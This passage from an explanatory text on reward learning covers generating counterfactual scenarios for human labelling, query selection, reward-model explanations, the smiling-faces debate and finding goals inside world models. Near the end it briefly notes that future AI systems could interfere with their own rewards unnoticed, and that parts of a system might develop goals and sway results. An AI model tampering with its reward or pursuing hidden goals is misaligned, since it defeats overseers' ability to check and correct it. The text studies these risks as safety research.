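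The new method had an advantage in this comparison because, with λ set to 0, it could request labels for any point on the map, whereas the others could request them only for places the agent had visited. A simpler method that requested labels for random points also learned the task, but needed more of them. In a car-racing game, by contrast, the new method worked best when it was limited to realistic sequences, meaning those that were possible under the generative model. Although training and test conditions were the same in this game, the method did better than labelling real episodes, mostly because those lacked variety and rarely showed anything unsafe. When the researchers tested it under the training conditions on the map and in a task with handwritten digits, however, it did no better than labelling real examples, and sometimes did worse.

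Reddy and colleagues used a program to supply all the labels. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the method with real people in a 3D arena that contained apples and a cliff edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the camera would show. Contractors then spent ten hours watching 700 clips generated by the network and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

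The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary agent ate all three apples, but fell more than 900 times while learning to avoid the edge.

Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to rate moments by how close the nearest apple was. An agent that maximised these ratings would walk up to an apple and stand there. The labelling itself would not have revealed this flaw, but the researchers noticed it and wrote an extra rule that rewarded eating.

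### Choosing the question and the street

Labels are expensive, so it helps to ask the questions that reveal most. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, draw several possible sets of desires from what the program currently considers likely. They generate the behaviour that would be best under each, then ask the person to compare the two behaviours whose comparison is expected to be most informative. They measure this by

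information gain = uncertainty about the desires before the answer − expected uncertainty after it.

They also redesign the surroundings to increase the gain. The café street shows why this helps. Suppose the walker believes the café is open and is equally likely to prefer bread or coffee, with the same values and walking costs as before. The developer asks whether the walker would rather go to the café or the bakery. An answer that fully revealed the walker's preference would provide 1 bit of information.

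| Street | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Bakery sells bread and coffee | 0.16 |
| Bakery's coffee machine is broken | 0.41 |
| Machine is broken and the bakery is as close as the café | 0.47 |

On the first street, someone who wants coffee might go to either shop. Breaking the machine removes that overlap, and moving the bakery removes the effect of the longer walk. Tung and colleagues report that their method learned people's preferences more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods. But it assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of listed features, such as path length and type of ground, so its questions can't cover a desire that depends on an unlisted feature.

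Invented behaviour can also help people understand what a reward model has learned. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents viewers with two short sequences of behaviour that start from the same situation, along with the average reward for each. If driving straight gets 4 and swerving gets 2, a viewer may guess that the model penalises swerving. The program's criteria for choosing pairs include that the sequences are short and similar but have very different rewards.

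To test the explanations, Wehner and colleagues gave 1,000 such pairs to a neural network that stood in for a person. The network's predictions of the rewards of new sequences improved but were not perfect. A network can pick up numerical patterns that a person would miss, so the result doesn't show that people would learn as much. The "realisticness" criterion measures only whether the invented sequence gets a high learned reward, so an unrealistic sequence can score well if the reward model is wrong.

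A viewer's guess about swerving still needs a test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes one for reward models that score written answers. The program adds the supposed cause to the answer with the lower score, removes it from the one with the higher score, and has the reward model score both again. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. Similarly, a developer could add a swerve to the straight drive and remove the swerve from the other drive.

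### The smiling-faces problem

A proposal by Hibbard (2001) shows why a developer should search for the cases that a model rates highest. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, he suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. What these machines learned would serve as the built-in values of more intelligent machines, which would learn to do whatever made people happy.

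In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objects that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The concepts "smiling human face" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit the training photographs and any held-out photographs from the same source, because none of them shows a microscopic smiley face. Both concepts would therefore get the same score on the held-out test.

An enormous number of concepts fit the photographs. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and each possible concept divides them into smiles and everything else. The concept a program learns depends on how it generalises as well as on the photographs.

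Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a story that may not be true. Researchers train a network on 100 photographs to detect camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classifies another 100 held-out photographs. It then fails the army's own tests. In both of the researchers' sets, the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network could pass the held-out test by distinguishing the weather.

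In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard answered that even simple networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human faces. This is true once somebody has thought to include smiley faces in the training data. Yudkowsky replied that developers can't list every such case in advance.

A search makes the dispute more practical because it can produce cases that nobody listed. Suppose a program has learned from videos of the bakery to estimate whether customers got what they wanted. Satisfied customers usually leave with a paper bag, so the program may have learned to look for bags. Held-out videos of the same bakery would not reveal this, but a search for the scene with the highest estimated satisfaction may produce a customer carrying twenty empty bags. The developer can then label that scene, retrain the program and search again.

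The developer also has to ask labellers the right question about each scene. Yudkowsky points out that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could satisfy it by forcing people's faces into permanent smiles. If labellers judge only whether a face is smiling, they will confirm the machine's high rating of such a scene. They need to judge whether the person is happy, which requires knowing what caused the smile.

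Some invented scenes may have no agreed answer. Yudkowsky's example is a patient on life support with severe brain damage. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not settle whether switching off the machine would be killing, because nobody then had faced the question. Anyone who labels such a case makes a new moral judgment, and people may disagree.

### Finding a person's goals inside a world model

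All these methods require the developer to build or train a simulator of behaviour. A capable AI system may already contain one, because predicting the world requires predicting people. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen et al., 2022) proposes using this internal simulator to work out what a particular person wants, and then having the system pursue that.

The proposal starts by finding the part of the world model that represents the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in each situation. This could include situations that the person has never faced, since the model may also draw on what it has learned from psychology or from other people. A second program then gives each possible desire a weight:

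weight of a desire = simplicity of the desire / share of random policies that satisfy it at least as well as the person does.

Suppose the walker buys bread every day. If 2% of random policies would obtain at least as much bread, and 50% would obtain at least as much coffee, a desire for bread gets 25 times the weight of an equally simple desire for coffee (1/0.02 against 1/0.5). A desire to avoid bread gets very little weight, since almost any random policy would satisfy it better. The method can therefore distinguish a desire from its opposite, which simplicity alone can't do, but only because it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

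To calculate the shares, the developer must replace the person's policy in the world model with a random one and see what happens. This is much harder than Déletang and colleagues' resets, because nobody has labelled the part that represents the person. Gillen and colleagues say it is unclear, even in principle, how to find such a part in a neural network, and one of them concludes that this is the main obstacle to putting the idea into practice. The group built only a very small example, with short lists of possible desires, policies and surroundings.

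They raise several other doubts:

- The search might pick out something other than a person. A chess program or a thermostat has a simpler goal and may pursue it more effectively.
- People may be so inconsistent that the best-fitting simple desire is one they would reject.
- The result depends on how the method measures simplicity, and they don't know which measure would work.
- The random policies need a starting point. If every trial begins when the person is about to die, it is hard to tell a good policy from a bad one. Starting at birth also seems odd to them.
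- Parts of the system might develop goals of their own, and one part might try to influence the result.

By the end, one of them also doubted that advanced AI would have the separate world model the proposal assumes. The approach is best seen as a description of what a developer would need, and the most important piece is still missing.

### When a search finds nothing wrong

A search for extreme ratings can find faults in the simulator instead of the model. If the simulator lets a walker pass through the bakery wall, the highest-rated walk may go through it, and we would learn little about real walkers from a person's judgment of that walk. In the car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues at first got sequences that nobody could understand, even when they gave realism a lot of weight. They had to start each sequence from a real scene and restrict how the scene could change. Such limits make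 the sequences easier to judge, but they also rule out some of the unusual cases the search was meant to find.

People may also miss what is wrong with a scene that looks realistic. Most viewers believed the mimed box was heavy, and a search that maximises a model's confidence may find such performances by accident. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise danger when they see it, but warn that this assumption may fail for future AI systems, which could interfere with their own rewards without people noticing.

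Even with a perfect simulator and perfect judges, finding no bad case doesn't prove that there are none, because the search can get stuck. When Chandra and colleagues tried to generate a flashback that would change how viewers saw a later scene, their program often settled on a poor solution. It did better when it kept 100 candidates at each step instead of one.

Random sampling puts an upper limit on how common bad cases are likely to be. If a developer checks 1,000 random walks and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such walks are bad. But an agent that acts on the model selects for high predicted reward. At each planning step, Rahtz and colleagues' agent generated 128 random sequences and followed the one with the highest predicted reward. If 0.3% of sequences were bad and those had the highest predicted rewards of all, the agent would choose a bad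 one in 32% of its planning steps.
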